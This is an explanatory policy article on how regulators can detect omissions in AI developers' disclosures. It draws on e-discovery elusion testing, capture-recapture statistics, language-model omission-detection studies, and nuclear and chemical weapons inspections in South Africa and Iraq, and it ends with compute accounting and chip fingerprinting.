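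A court order in the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (FindLaw) shows the problem this step avoids. In March 2023 Deal Genius reported that its search had set aside 590,706 files as irrelevant. In June it reported 662,502 without explaining the difference. Any estimate of how many relevant files the search missed depends on how many files were set aside.

Next, the reviewer lists what the law requires and notes where the submission meets each item. Some items can be checked by counting. For example, the EU Code requires at least five samples per relevant evaluation, so a Model Report with 40 such evaluations should come with at least 200 samples. Other omissions are harder to detect. If a report mentions no changes to a model's safeguards, the developer may have made none or may have left them out. Requiring the developer to write "none" on a form removes this ambiguity, because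 a false "none" is an incorrect statement that the regulator can punish.

The official then follows every cross-reference, such as a mention of an appendix or an outside evaluator's findings, and records whether she has the document. Gaps in numbering can also reveal missing documents. If the submission contains test reports 1 to 6 and 8 to 11, she can ask for number 7. What she may conclude if the developer refuses is a separate question.

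Software can do part of this work, though not yet reliably. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a test of AI systems on legal briefs with planted citation errors. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than wrong ones, so a person would still have to look up everything it flagged.

She then compares figures, dates and version numbers across documents. The Model Report may say that hacking tests ended on June 3, while an incident report mentions one on June 20. Or a summary may give 1,240 attempts when the results tables add up to 1,130. The other 110 attempts may have crashed or succeeded.

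People are bad at noticing such conflicts in unfamiliar text, especially when the two statements are far apart in a long document, according to psychological research cited in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026). The conflicts are much easier to see in a table that lists every figure beside its source. A language model can fill in the table, but it will misread some figures. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), the three best models averaged 92.6% accuracy when extracting data from research articles. If a model with that accuracy reads the same 500 figures in two documents that agree completely, and its errors are independent, about 70 pairs will appear to conflict.

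Inconsistent names also cause false conflicts. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models. They had to match model names before comparing results, because sources may call the same model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Many of these differences probably come from different test conditions, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions but rarely proves concealment.

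Finally, she draws a random sample from the files that nobody has read. This is the only step that doesn't depend on knowing what to look for, so it can turn up a kind of document that nobody expected.

### Testing what a search missed

Suppose the official's search marks 20,000 of the 200,000 files as likely to concern hacking tests. Her team reads those and finds that 14,400 are relevant. Some of the 180,000 unread files may also be relevant, perhaps because an engineer used a nickname for a test that the search didn't include.

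To estimate how many relevant files were missed, the team reads a random sample of 1,500 of the 180,000 files that the search set aside. Lawyers call this an elusion test. If three of the 1,500 are relevant, the estimated elusion rate, the share of set-aside files that are relevant, is 3 ÷ 1,500, or 0.2%. At that rate, the search missed about 360 relevant files. It found 14,400 of about 14,760, so its recall, the share of relevant files that it found, is about 97.6%.

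Because the sample contained only three missed files, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% range runs from roughly 75 to 1,050 missed files, so recall could be anywhere from about 93% to 99.5%. If the search had missed 75 files, a sample of this size would contain three or more of them about 2.5% of the time, and if it had missed 1,050, the sample would contain three or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

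Even if a sample of 1,500 files contained no relevant ones, the search could have missed some. If it had missed 360, each file in the sample would have a 99.8% chance of being irrelevant, and all 1,500 would be irrelevant about 5% of the time (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰). The team could therefore say with 95% confidence only that the search missed fewer than about 360 files.

The amount of reading required rises quickly as the team tries to rule out smaller numbers of relevant files. The table shows how many of the 180,000 files the team would have to read, without finding anything relevant, to rule out each number with 95% confidence.

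| Number of missed files to rule out | Files to read | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 360 or more | 1,500 | 50 |
| 100 or more | 5,300 | 180 |
| 10 or more | 46,600 | 1,550 |
| 1 or more | 171,000 | 5,700 |

Choosing files more cleverly does not avoid this. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved that any method with such a guarantee must read a number of set-aside files roughly proportional to the size of the pool divided by the number of missed files it has to rule out. This holds even if the method can read all the marked files and choose each file based on those it has already read. A random sample of files, like an auditor's random sample of test runs, will probably miss a single log that a developer has buried.

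They also show that the guarantee holds only if the team settles on its search before it looks at the sample. Suppose the three relevant files in the sample all use the nickname "Lantern" for a test, and the team adds that word to its search. The improved search probably misses fewer files, but the team needs a fresh sample to estimate how many it misses, because it used the old one to choose the new word.

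Deal Genius's elusion test shows the value and limits of the method. The company sampled 2,397 of its set-aside files and found two relevant ones, a rate of about 0.08%. The court's special master, Philip Favro, applied this rate to all 662,502 files and estimated that the search had missed about 530. He did not give the 95% range, which is roughly 70 to 2,000. The other company, O2COOL, then proposed searching for two people's names. That search returned 28 files, all relevant and none in the sample.

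Favro wrote that this outcome raised questions about the test's reliability, and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search. The order was sensible, but the test had not failed. The sample covered about 0.4% of the pool, so it had a roughly 90% chance of containing none of those 28 files, and 28 is well within the estimate of 530. The test could estimate how many files the search had missed, but not which ones. O2COOL knew whose names mattered, and searching for them turned up more relevant files than reading 2,397 at random. An AI regulator could similarly search for the names of the engineers who run hacking tests.

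Favro's better point was that Deal Genius had collected many emails from outside the relevant years, which enlarged the pool and lowered the elusion rate without improving the search. If a developer added another 180,000 irrelevant files to the pool in the earlier example, the rate would halve to 0.1%, but the search would still have missed about 360 files. A sample of 1,500 would then contain one or two relevant files on average instead of three, so the estimate would be less precise. A regulator should therefore look at the estimated number of missed files and its range rather than rely on a low rate.

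Deal Genius's sample size is customary. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 files is enough to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, and this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399". For 180,000 files, that margin is 3,600 files. The real margin is much smaller when few files are relevant, but a regulator would do better to choose a sample size based on how many missed files it can tolerate.

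*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in legal document searches, points out that the test can also make recall look too high. The test covers only the set-aside files, so it misses any mistakes the team made in the files it read. In the example, the team rejected 5,600 of the 20,000 marked files. If it was wrong about 5% of those, it lost another 280 relevant files, and recall falls from 97.6% to about 95.7%. Checking a second sample, drawn from the files the team read, would reveal such mistakes.

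The number of mistakes the team made depends on who judges. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, analysed a review of 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. Junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that an expert thought relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior lawyers had accepted. Even the same expert can judge the same document differently the second time. A recall of 97.6% therefore means finding 97.6% of what this team considers relevant. A regulator can reduce the problem by writing down what counts as a hacking test before anyone starts reading.

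### Comparing the findings of two teams

Reviewers may also overlook gaps in documents they have read, such as a test result without its conditions. To estimate how many gaps remain, a regulator can use a method for counting animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to the biologist Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord. The method is called capture-recapture because he needed two catches and a count of the fish that appeared in both.

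Two teams can estimate how many gaps a disclosure has by searching it separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the first team finds 60 gaps and the second finds 50, with 40 on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's gaps. If it also found two-thirds of all the gaps, there are about 75 in total. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number of gaps they share (60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75). Together the teams found 70 different gaps (60 + 50 − 40), so about five remain unfound.

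The simple formula gives no margin of error and tends to be slightly low. Webster and Kemp derived a more exact average for the number missed:

(60 − 40 + 1) × (50 − 40 + 1) ÷ (40 − 2) ≈ 6

The standard deviation is about 3.5, so the disclosure could easily contain two unfound gaps or ten.

Both formulas assume that every gap is equally easy to find. If both teams tend to miss the same ones, the estimate is too low. Suppose the disclosure also has 30 gaps that only a specialist in model testing would notice, and both teams consist of lawyers. Neither team finds any of the 30, so the counts stay at 60, 50 and 40, and the estimate stays at 75, although the true total is 105.

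The error can occur even when every gap can be found. Suppose a disclosure has 50 easy gaps, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, which each team has a 20% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 55 gaps, and they share 42 or 43, nearly all of them easy. Together they have found 67 or 68 different gaps. The formula gives a total of about 71, so the teams would think that about four remain, when the real number is more than 30. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) describes the same bias in surveys where some people are easier to reach than others in both rounds.

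Teams with different specialities can make the opposite mistake. If lawyers look mainly for missing legal items and engineers mainly for missing test conditions, their lists will share few gaps and the estimate will be too high. An overestimate is the safer error for a regulator because it leads to a longer search than necessary. Teams with different specialities also find more gaps between them.

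More reviewers help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), a study of software development, puts the minimum for usable estimates at four. With several reviewers, a regulator can use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao that works better when some gaps are harder to find than others. To estimate how many gaps remain, the regulator squares the number that exactly one reviewer found and divides by twice the number that exactly two found. If exactly one reviewer found each of 12 gaps and exactly two found each of nine others, about eight remain (144 ÷ 18), though even this estimate is best read as a minimum. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applied versions of the formula that worked well in simulations of deciding when lawyers can stop searching.

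A small office may want to use a language model as the second team. Pairing the model with a human team is better than running the model twice, provided that the model and the humans make different mistakes. Two runs of one model would be a bad choice because they are likely to overlook the same things, which would make the disclosure look nearly complete.

### How well language models find omissions

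A simple program can do some completeness checks, such as looking for empty fields. Reuel and colleagues did this for their collection of test results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Older programs do worse on ordinary prose. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), one such tool, which looks for the items that EU data protection law requires in a privacy policy, had a recall of 40%, and 59% of what it reported was right.

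Language models read prose well, but they have had particular trouble noticing what is missing from it. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code. They gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The best model scored about 71% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. Three of the models did far better at spotting added lines. They also did better when a marker showed where each missing line had been, which suggests that a blacked-out passage is easier to notice than one deleted without a mark.

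Those models are now old, and an ordinary comparison program can find every line deleted between two versions of a text without a language model. Regulators more often need to know whether a summary leaves out something important from a longer document that uses different words. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether models can detect such omissions in doctors' notes. They gave a model the transcript of a consultation and a note about it, and asked whether the note was faulty. Some notes omitted a fact from the transcript, and others contained a false or altered one.

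The study tested eight ways of questioning the models. Given a faulty note and a correct version of the same note, the models rated the faulty one lower 79% to 94% of the time if it contained something false, but only 50% to 63% of the time if it omitted something. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Changing the wording of the question or asking it eight times helped little.

Breaking up the task helped more. In the better methods, the model first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each appears in the note. The table shows how often four methods flagged notes with an omission and notes without one. The last two columns apply those rates to a regulator with 1,000 summaries, 100 of which omit something important from the reports they summarise.

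| Method | Flags when something is missing | Flags when nothing is missing | Omissions found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of ten, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 8 | 59 |
| Yes or no, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 42 | 289 |
| List the facts and check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% | 25 | 24 |
| List and check the facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 37 | 56 |

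Even the most useful of these methods would miss most of the omissions. All of them did badly when a fact missing from one part of the note was mentioned in another. The same problem could arise with a disclosure if its conclusion mentioned in passing a successful test that the results section left out.

Fox and colleagues ran the ordinary methods on one family of models with reasoning switched off to save money, so a regulator that spends more could get better results. A second family of models did somewhat better, catching about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors also missed most omissions, catching only a quarter to a third of those planted in messages to patients and about the same share of false statements.

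A regulator can use the successful method wherever it holds the longer document. For example, a model could list every finding in an outside evaluator's report and check whether the developer's summary mentions each one. The model could also start from the list of legal requirements. But if the regulator has only the summary, the model has no source from which to list the findings.

Several studies have tested whether models can check documents against a list of requirements. Medical journals use a checklist called CONSORT for reports of clinical trials. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on applying it to 50 articles, and their accuracy ranged from 67% to 84%. Human reviewers then examined 2,210 of one model's judgements on other articles and found 81% correct, 10% partly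 correct and 8% wrong. The model often marked an item as missing when there was nothing to report, such as when a trial's plan had not changed. An AI regulator would have the same problem with incidents and changes to safeguards, which is another reason to make developers write "none" when there were none.

Models also differ in how strictly they score. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compared three models' scores for the same 20 articles. On average, ChatGPT-4o rated the articles 81% complete, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 55%. The models agreed almost perfectly on whether an article stated its background and aims, but much less on whether it explained why a trial had stopped. The study had no human scores for comparison, so it can't show which model was right, but it does show that a regulator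 shouldn't reject a report just because one model gives it a low score.

The results for AI policy documents are similar. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) found that models' scores for how well such documents covered various safety activities differed from experts' by one to two points on a five-point scale. It recommends using models to draft summaries and point out possible differences, with people making the judgements.

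Models may be most useful for the initial search. In the opioid case, a generative AI tool found 88% of the documents the expert considered relevant, while an older machine-learning process found 64%. Cormack and Grossman argue that this comparison is unfair because junior lawyers had rejected many of the documents the older tool found. Without that step, the older tool found 97%, though it required much more human review. They also matched the generative tool's result with a cheap method that learned from 2,000 human decisions. They have a stake in that method because they helped develop it, but their reanalysis shows that the human reviewers mattered more than the choice of software.

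It is unclear whether the AI Office or any of the American state offices uses language models to check disclosures. The AI Office would have good reason to, given how few staff it has. Tools that check compliance with the AI Act exist, but *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) calls them under-examined. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well models judge compliance from technical documentation. Its documents are written to match a chosen level of compliance, so it measures whether a model can detect problems that appear in the text, but a real developer's documentation may omit them.

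Developers could run the same tools before filing and fix whatever the tools flag. Their reports would then contain more of the required items, which is useful, but a good score from the regulator's tool would be weaker evidence that nothing is missing.

### Format rules

All these methods need files that a computer can read. If a developer sends scanned images of its test logs, the official can't search them until software has converted them to text, and the search can miss files if the text contains errors.

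The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which governs model evaluations and fines, also requires companies to send documents digitally and sign them with a qualified electronic signature, the most secure type in EU law. Any later change to a signed document makes the signature invalid, so the signature reveals changes much as a hash does. The Commission treats a document as not received if any part of it is unusable, if it contains malware or if the Commission can't verify the signature. It must tell the sender without undue delay and allow reasonable time to fix the problem.

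Rejecting unusable files helps keep disclosures complete, because otherwise a developer could send a corrupted log and say that it had disclosed the test. Someone has to open a file to find out that it is unusable, which is another reason to check every file when it arrives. The regulation doesn't clearly extend these rules to Model Reports or to answers to information requests, so the Commission would be wise to repeat them in each request.

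A company's written observations on the Commission's preliminary findings must follow stricter rules. The text must allow character recognition, and the company must number the pages and paragraphs, which makes cross-references easier to follow. The observations may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, which is about 40,000 words in total. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length.

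The page limit lets an official read the company's whole argument in a day or two. It shouldn't give the company an excuse to omit evidence, which can go into the annexes. But "proportionate" has no fixed meaning, and a company could still put an awkward log in the middle of several thousand pages of annexes. The regulation does not require an index of the annexes or a list of files with their hashes. Either would take the company little time to produce and would save the Commission much work.

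### Files that never arrived

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also proved that an official who reads only the files a search has marked learns nothing certain about the others. The 20,000 marked files would look the same even if all 180,000 unread files were relevant. The same argument applies to files that a developer withholds. The official would receive the same 200,000 files whether the developer had withheld nothing or a thousand test logs, so she could not put a limit on how much is missing even by reading them all.

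The files may still contain hints of an omission, such as a missing number in a series, a total that doesn't add up or a reference to an absent document. Each gives the Commission something specific to request under Article 91. These hints are a good way to find honest mistakes, but a developer that wants to hide its eleventh test can renumber the reports and change the totals. It has to make those changes everywhere, which is harder in 200,000 files of emails, invoices and meeting notes than in a 30-page report. In this respect a very large disclosure is more useful to a regulator than a short one, despite the work involved.

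The Commission could also ask the developer to run an elusion test on the files it decided not to send, as Deal Genius had to do, and to report how many files were in the pool, how many were sampled and how many of those were relevant. Unless an outsider drew and read the sample, the Commission would have to trust the developer's count. The test would also cover only the files that the developer had collected for its search, so it would miss the log of the eleventh test if an engineer kept that log on a machine that nobody searched.

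## Whether outside knowledge is needed: evidence from weapons declarations

If a regulator can't tell from a developer's own files how much is missing, it has to compare them with information from elsewhere. Weapons inspectors have done this for decades. In South Africa in the early 1990s, they reconstructed years of uranium production to check a declared stock. In Iraq in 2002, they found real gaps in a declaration of about 12,000 pages, although the weapons they suspected turned out not to exist.

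### From declared to undeclared material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Each country declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors count and measure them. According to the IAEA, the system focused mainly on what countries declared until the agency discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme.

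In 1991, after the Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq's nuclear declarations were broadly correct but left out a weapons programme. Iraq had accepted full inspections, and its declared reactor fuel was where it should have been. But some of the secret work had taken place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre where inspectors regularly checked the fuel.

Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's governing bodies affirmed that the agency had to verify that countries' declarations were both correct and complete, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. A declaration is complete if the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The agency already had the authority to check this under its existing agreements, but it had few tools for doing so.

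In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but chemical analysis of samples from its laboratory indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. In 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement, and the agency began the work that led to the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997.

Besides nuclear material, countries that accept the protocol must declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no such material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site and their plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can ask to visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site, and can take environmental samples at places the country did not declare.

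Countries also report exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and the agency can ask the importing country to confirm a shipment. A country that tries to hide a purchase therefore risks the seller's government reporting it.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa signed its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency in September 1991, after producing highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, for more than a decade without inspections. The agency's member states asked it to verify that the declared stock was complete. Weighing the declared uranium could not show whether South Africa had kept any back, so the inspectors tried to work out how much its plants had made.

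They used the fact that enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium, which is about 0.7% uranium-235, into a product with a higher share of it and waste with a lower share. The uranium-235 in the product and the waste should add up to the amount that went in.

Suppose a plant takes in 100,000 kg of natural uranium containing 711 kg of uranium-235. The operator declares 500 kg of product enriched to 90%, which contains 450 kg of uranium-235, and 99,500 kg of waste at 0.2%, which contains 199 kg. Together the product and waste account for 649 kg, so 62 kg is missing. That is more than twice the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kg for one bomb. But if the waste really contains 0.26%, only about 2 kg is missing.

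The inspectors ran into this difficulty at the pilot plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that their calculation showed an apparent discrepancy, but does not give its size. The operator had measured the product carefully but had no formal programme for measuring the waste, because the waste was worth so little.

The team therefore looked for other evidence of what the plant had produced. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records, which the team considered insufficient. It then supplied accounts, import figures and records of electricity consumption. Many of these went back to the mid-1970s, although the agreement required a country to keep records for only five years. The team checked a random selection for consistency and studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated, much as an auditor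 combines random sampling with a search of the riskiest records.

The records agreed with each other and with the declared production. They all came from the operator, so they were not independent in the way a supplier's records would be. But staff had made them over fifteen years to run the plant and control its costs, and anyone forging them convincingly would have had to change the electricity, feed and product figures consistently.

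The electricity figures began only in 1980. The plant had produced highly enriched uranium from January 1978 until August 1979, when technical problems stopped it for nearly two years. The team could therefore use electricity to check production after the restart but not the earlier production, which was enough for South Africa's first bomb. South Africa also withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers' identities.

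In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete, which is a weaker claim than saying it was complete. After the agency had made four more visits and examined many thousands of records, the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that the discrepancy had shrunk substantially and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared highly enriched uranium matched what the pilot plant could have produced. A discrepancy at a second plant, which made uranium for power stations, was still unresolved.

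Between the two reports, in March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It had completed six devices and made the uranium core of a seventh. By September 6, 1991, ten days before the inspection agreement took effect, workers had melted down all the uranium from the weapons and returned it to the civilian stock. South Africa had to declare the material it held on September 30, so it could submit a complete inventory without disclosing that any of the material had been in a bomb.

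In 1992, while South Africa's weapons programme was still secret, an outside tip led inspectors to visit a military site at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. They reported a storage building with a large concrete ramp, but no evidence that anyone had used the site for nuclear tests. According to the 1993 report, South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests there in the 1970s and then abandoned the site. Inspectors could say much more about the programme once the government had described it and given them access to its staff and logbooks.

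### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

Iraq was much less willing to help. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its missiles with a range of more than 150 km. Iraq submitted several declarations that it called "full, final and complete", but inspectors found important omissions in them.

Foreign suppliers helped to expose one of the most serious omissions from weapons declarations. Inspectors learned that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, a food for bacteria, in the late 1980s, far more than its hospitals needed. They pressed Iraq to explain where the medium had gone, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents.

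The inspectors left in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, the month the Council gave Iraq 30 days to submit a new declaration. Iraq submitted it on December 7. UNMOVIC, the UN commission responsible for the chemical, biological and missile parts, reported in its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) that the declaration was more than 12,000 pages long, including supporting documents. *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002), by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government, gives the length as 11,807 pages. The two bodies may have counted the supporting documents differently.

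The main text of Iraq's weapons declaration was about 3,000 pages, according to UN News' *Chief UN arms inspector predicts initial analysis of Iraqi declaration* (2002). Some of it was in Arabic, and translation slowed the review. The IAEA counted about 2,100 pages in English and 300 in Arabic in the nuclear part.

The full text went to the Council's five permanent members, which could judge what might help other countries to build weapons. The other ten received an edited version on December 17, two days before the Council discussed it (Giraldo, *Assessment of the work of the Security Council*, 2003). RFE/RL (2002) put the edited version at 3,000 pages and Dawn at about 3,500. UNMOVIC's analysts had the full text for a week before December 17 but spent that week preparing the edited version.

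The inspectors could still assess Iraq's declaration quickly because they had an archive of earlier ones. Much of the biological part was a reorganised version of a 1997 declaration, and the chemical and missile parts were based on declarations from 1996. The nuclear part's account of the years before 1991 had no substantive changes from a 1998 declaration. Having recognised the old material, the inspectors could concentrate on what Iraq had added or removed. They found little new evidence about the weapons programmes, and several conflicts with other records.

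| Subject | What Iraq submitted | What other records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of growth medium | A document from 1999, without one of its tables | The original table, which listed about 650 kg more |
| Chemical bombs used from 1983 to 1988 | 19,500 bombs | 13,000 bombs, in an Iraqi air force document |
| People who had worked on the chemical, biological and missile programmes | About 400 names | More than 3,500 names, from interviews and documents |
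| Purity of VX, a nerve agent | Poor quality | Higher purity, at least in the laboratory |

The missing table is the clearest case for keeping an archive. Iraq had renumbered the pages of the document, so a reader without the 1999 copy would not have noticed the gap. Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, told the Council in *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003) that the renumbering made the omission appear deliberate. He calculated that the missing growth medium was enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax.

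The bomb figures came from a document that an inspector found in an air force safe in 1998. Iraqi officials took it from her and did not hand it over until late 2002. The 6,500-bomb difference represented about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, which Blix said inspectors had to treat as unaccounted for. Iraq might have hidden the bombs, or it might have kept poor records during a war.

A reviewer could also think something was omitted because they looked in the wrong part of a declaration. The nuclear part of Iraq's declaration did not mention its attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which some governments thought were for enriching uranium. The IAEA understood that Iraq had described them in the missile part, because Iraq said the tubes were for rockets.

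For most of the open questions, the inspectors had no evidence that contradicted Iraq's account, but too little to confirm it. Iraqi officials wanted the benefit of the doubt. In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, Blix (2003) replied that inspectors could not close a file just because Iraq said it couldn't prove a negative, though he did not claim that the weapons existed.

The missile part contained more new information, and inspectors learned of a breach from it. Iraq disclosed that it had tested a missile, the Al Samoud 2, beyond the permitted 150 km, with the longest flight reaching 183 km. UNMOVIC consulted outside experts, concluded that the missile was banned and ordered Iraq to destroy it.

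The inspectors also had the right to enter any site without notice. By the end of February 2003 they had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites and collected more than 300 chemical and biological samples. They had screened three-quarters of the samples, and the results were consistent with Iraq's declarations. They found a few empty chemical warheads. They also found about 3,000 pages of documents, many of them on enriching uranium with lasers, in a scientist's home, where a search of government offices alone would have missed them.

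Some physical evidence supported Iraq's claim that it had destroyed biological bombs in 1991. In February, Iraq's workers dug up two complete bombs and what Iraq described as the remains of 118 others at the place where it said it had destroyed them. UNMOVIC was still examining them when it sent its report to the Council.

### What later searches found

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched for weapons while the coalition controlled the country. It had access to captured officials and millions of pages of documents. In 2004 it reported that it had found only a small number of old chemical munitions and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had also ended that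 year.

The gaps in the declaration were still real. Officials had destroyed weapons without keeping proper records, and some had hidden what they did for reasons unrelated to a surviving arsenal. The survey group later reported that Iraqi staff had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been too afraid to tell the government. This may help explain why Iraq could never fully account for its anthrax.

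In the 1990s, growth medium that Iraq could not account for led inspectors to a biological weapons programme. In 2003, a similar gap was one reason to suspect Iraq of having a stockpile that did not exist. Outside records were useful for showing that Iraq's account was incomplete, but neither they nor the few months of inspections could show whether the missing material still existed.

Some of the outside information was also wrong. The British assessment called the declaration "neither current, accurate, nor complete". It compared the declaration with the archive and with a government dossier of September 2002, which said Iraq had usable chemical and biological weapons and was still developing nuclear ones. The assessment faulted Iraq for not addressing the dossier's claims. But Iraq didn't have these weapons to declare, so part of the apparent incompleteness came from errors in the dossier.

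An AI regulator could make the same mistake with an insider's tip. If an engineer reports an eleventh hacking test and the developer denies running it, the engineer may have misremembered a test of an earlier model. The regulator should look for a log, an invoice or another witness before it concludes that the developer left a test out.

### What an AI regulator could use instead

Many of the sources the weapons inspectors relied on have some equivalent in AI, but the AI Office would find several of these hard to access.

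| What weapons inspectors had | Closest equivalent in AI | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier declarations | Earlier Model Reports, system cards and incident reports | AI Office; the public has some |
| Operating and electricity records | Logs of computing jobs and data centres' electricity bills | Developers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers |
| Suppliers' sales records | Sales of AI chips and invoices for outside evaluations | Chip makers, cloud companies and evaluators |
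| Material and sites to sample | The model, which officials can test | Developer, with access for the AI Office under Article 92 |
| Entry to any site | None in the EU's rules for models | |

The archive should be the easiest of these to build. The regular updates under the EU Code will soon give the AI Office several versions of many Model Reports. Comparing them will show whether a test in June's report is missing from December's. Inspectors knew about the missing table because Iraq had submitted it before, but an archive can't reveal a test that a developer never reported.

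Suppliers could reveal more, since a company that rents computers to a developer knows how many it provided and when. But Article 91 doesn't cover a developer's suppliers, so the Commission might have to ask them to cooperate voluntarily. Some would be reluctant, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in AI developers to which they supply computing.

Physical evidence is the hardest kind to replace when checking AI disclosures. An enrichment plant leaves particles on its walls that inspectors can find years later, and uranium removed from one place has to be somewhere else. An AI developer can copy a model in minutes and still have the original, and can delete a test result without leaving any material unaccounted for. However, it can't recover the computing time it used.

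### Checking declared training runs

Researchers have proposed using computing records to check declared training runs, mostly for future international treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the IAEA's distinction between correctness and completeness. It describes six ways to monitor large-scale AI work, including security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats finding the chips as a separate task from checking what the known chips are doing. This separation makes sense because even perfect monitoring of declared chips would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

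The AI Act already requires developers to document how much computing, time and energy they used to train a model. A regulator could use these figures for the compute accounting that Brundage and colleagues suggest for auditors. The IAEA made a similar check when it compared the uranium South Africa declared with the amount its plant could have produced.

For example, suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and declares a single training run that used all of them for 60 days and took 2.5 × 10^25 operations. At full speed, the chips could have done about 10^26 operations in that time. Chips rarely run at full speed in training, so the regulator assumes that they reached 40% of it, or 4.1 × 10^25 operations. That leaves 1.6 × 10^25 operations unexplained, which is enough to train another model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But if the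 chips reached only 24% of full speed, the declared run accounts for all the operations they did.

The estimate depends on the assumed chip speed as much as the estimate for South Africa depended on the amount of uranium-235 left in the waste. Regulators could avoid much of the problem by requiring developers to record how heavily they use their chips during each training run. Electricity bills would provide a second check, but a less informative one than in South Africa, because a data centre, unlike an enrichment plant, can do several jobs on the same day, such as training a model, testing it and answering customers' questions.

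A more direct method records what the chips were working on. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a version in which each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it was processing. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the training records behind them. They would then rerun short stretches of the recorded training to check that they produce the same weights.

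Inspecting a small random sample of chips could detect a large hidden training run. If the run used 2,000 of the developer's 20,000 chips and left a fingerprint on each, a random sample of 29 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 2,000 (1 − 0.9²⁹). Inspectors would have to know about all 20,000 chips and trust that the developer couldn't alter the fingerprints.

The method would be almost useless for finding the eleventh hacking test. If that test used eight chips, a sample of 29 chips would have only about a 1% chance of including one of them. Even if it did, the fingerprint would match the declared model, because the test ran on the same weights used to serve customers, so the inspector would have no reason to ask about it.

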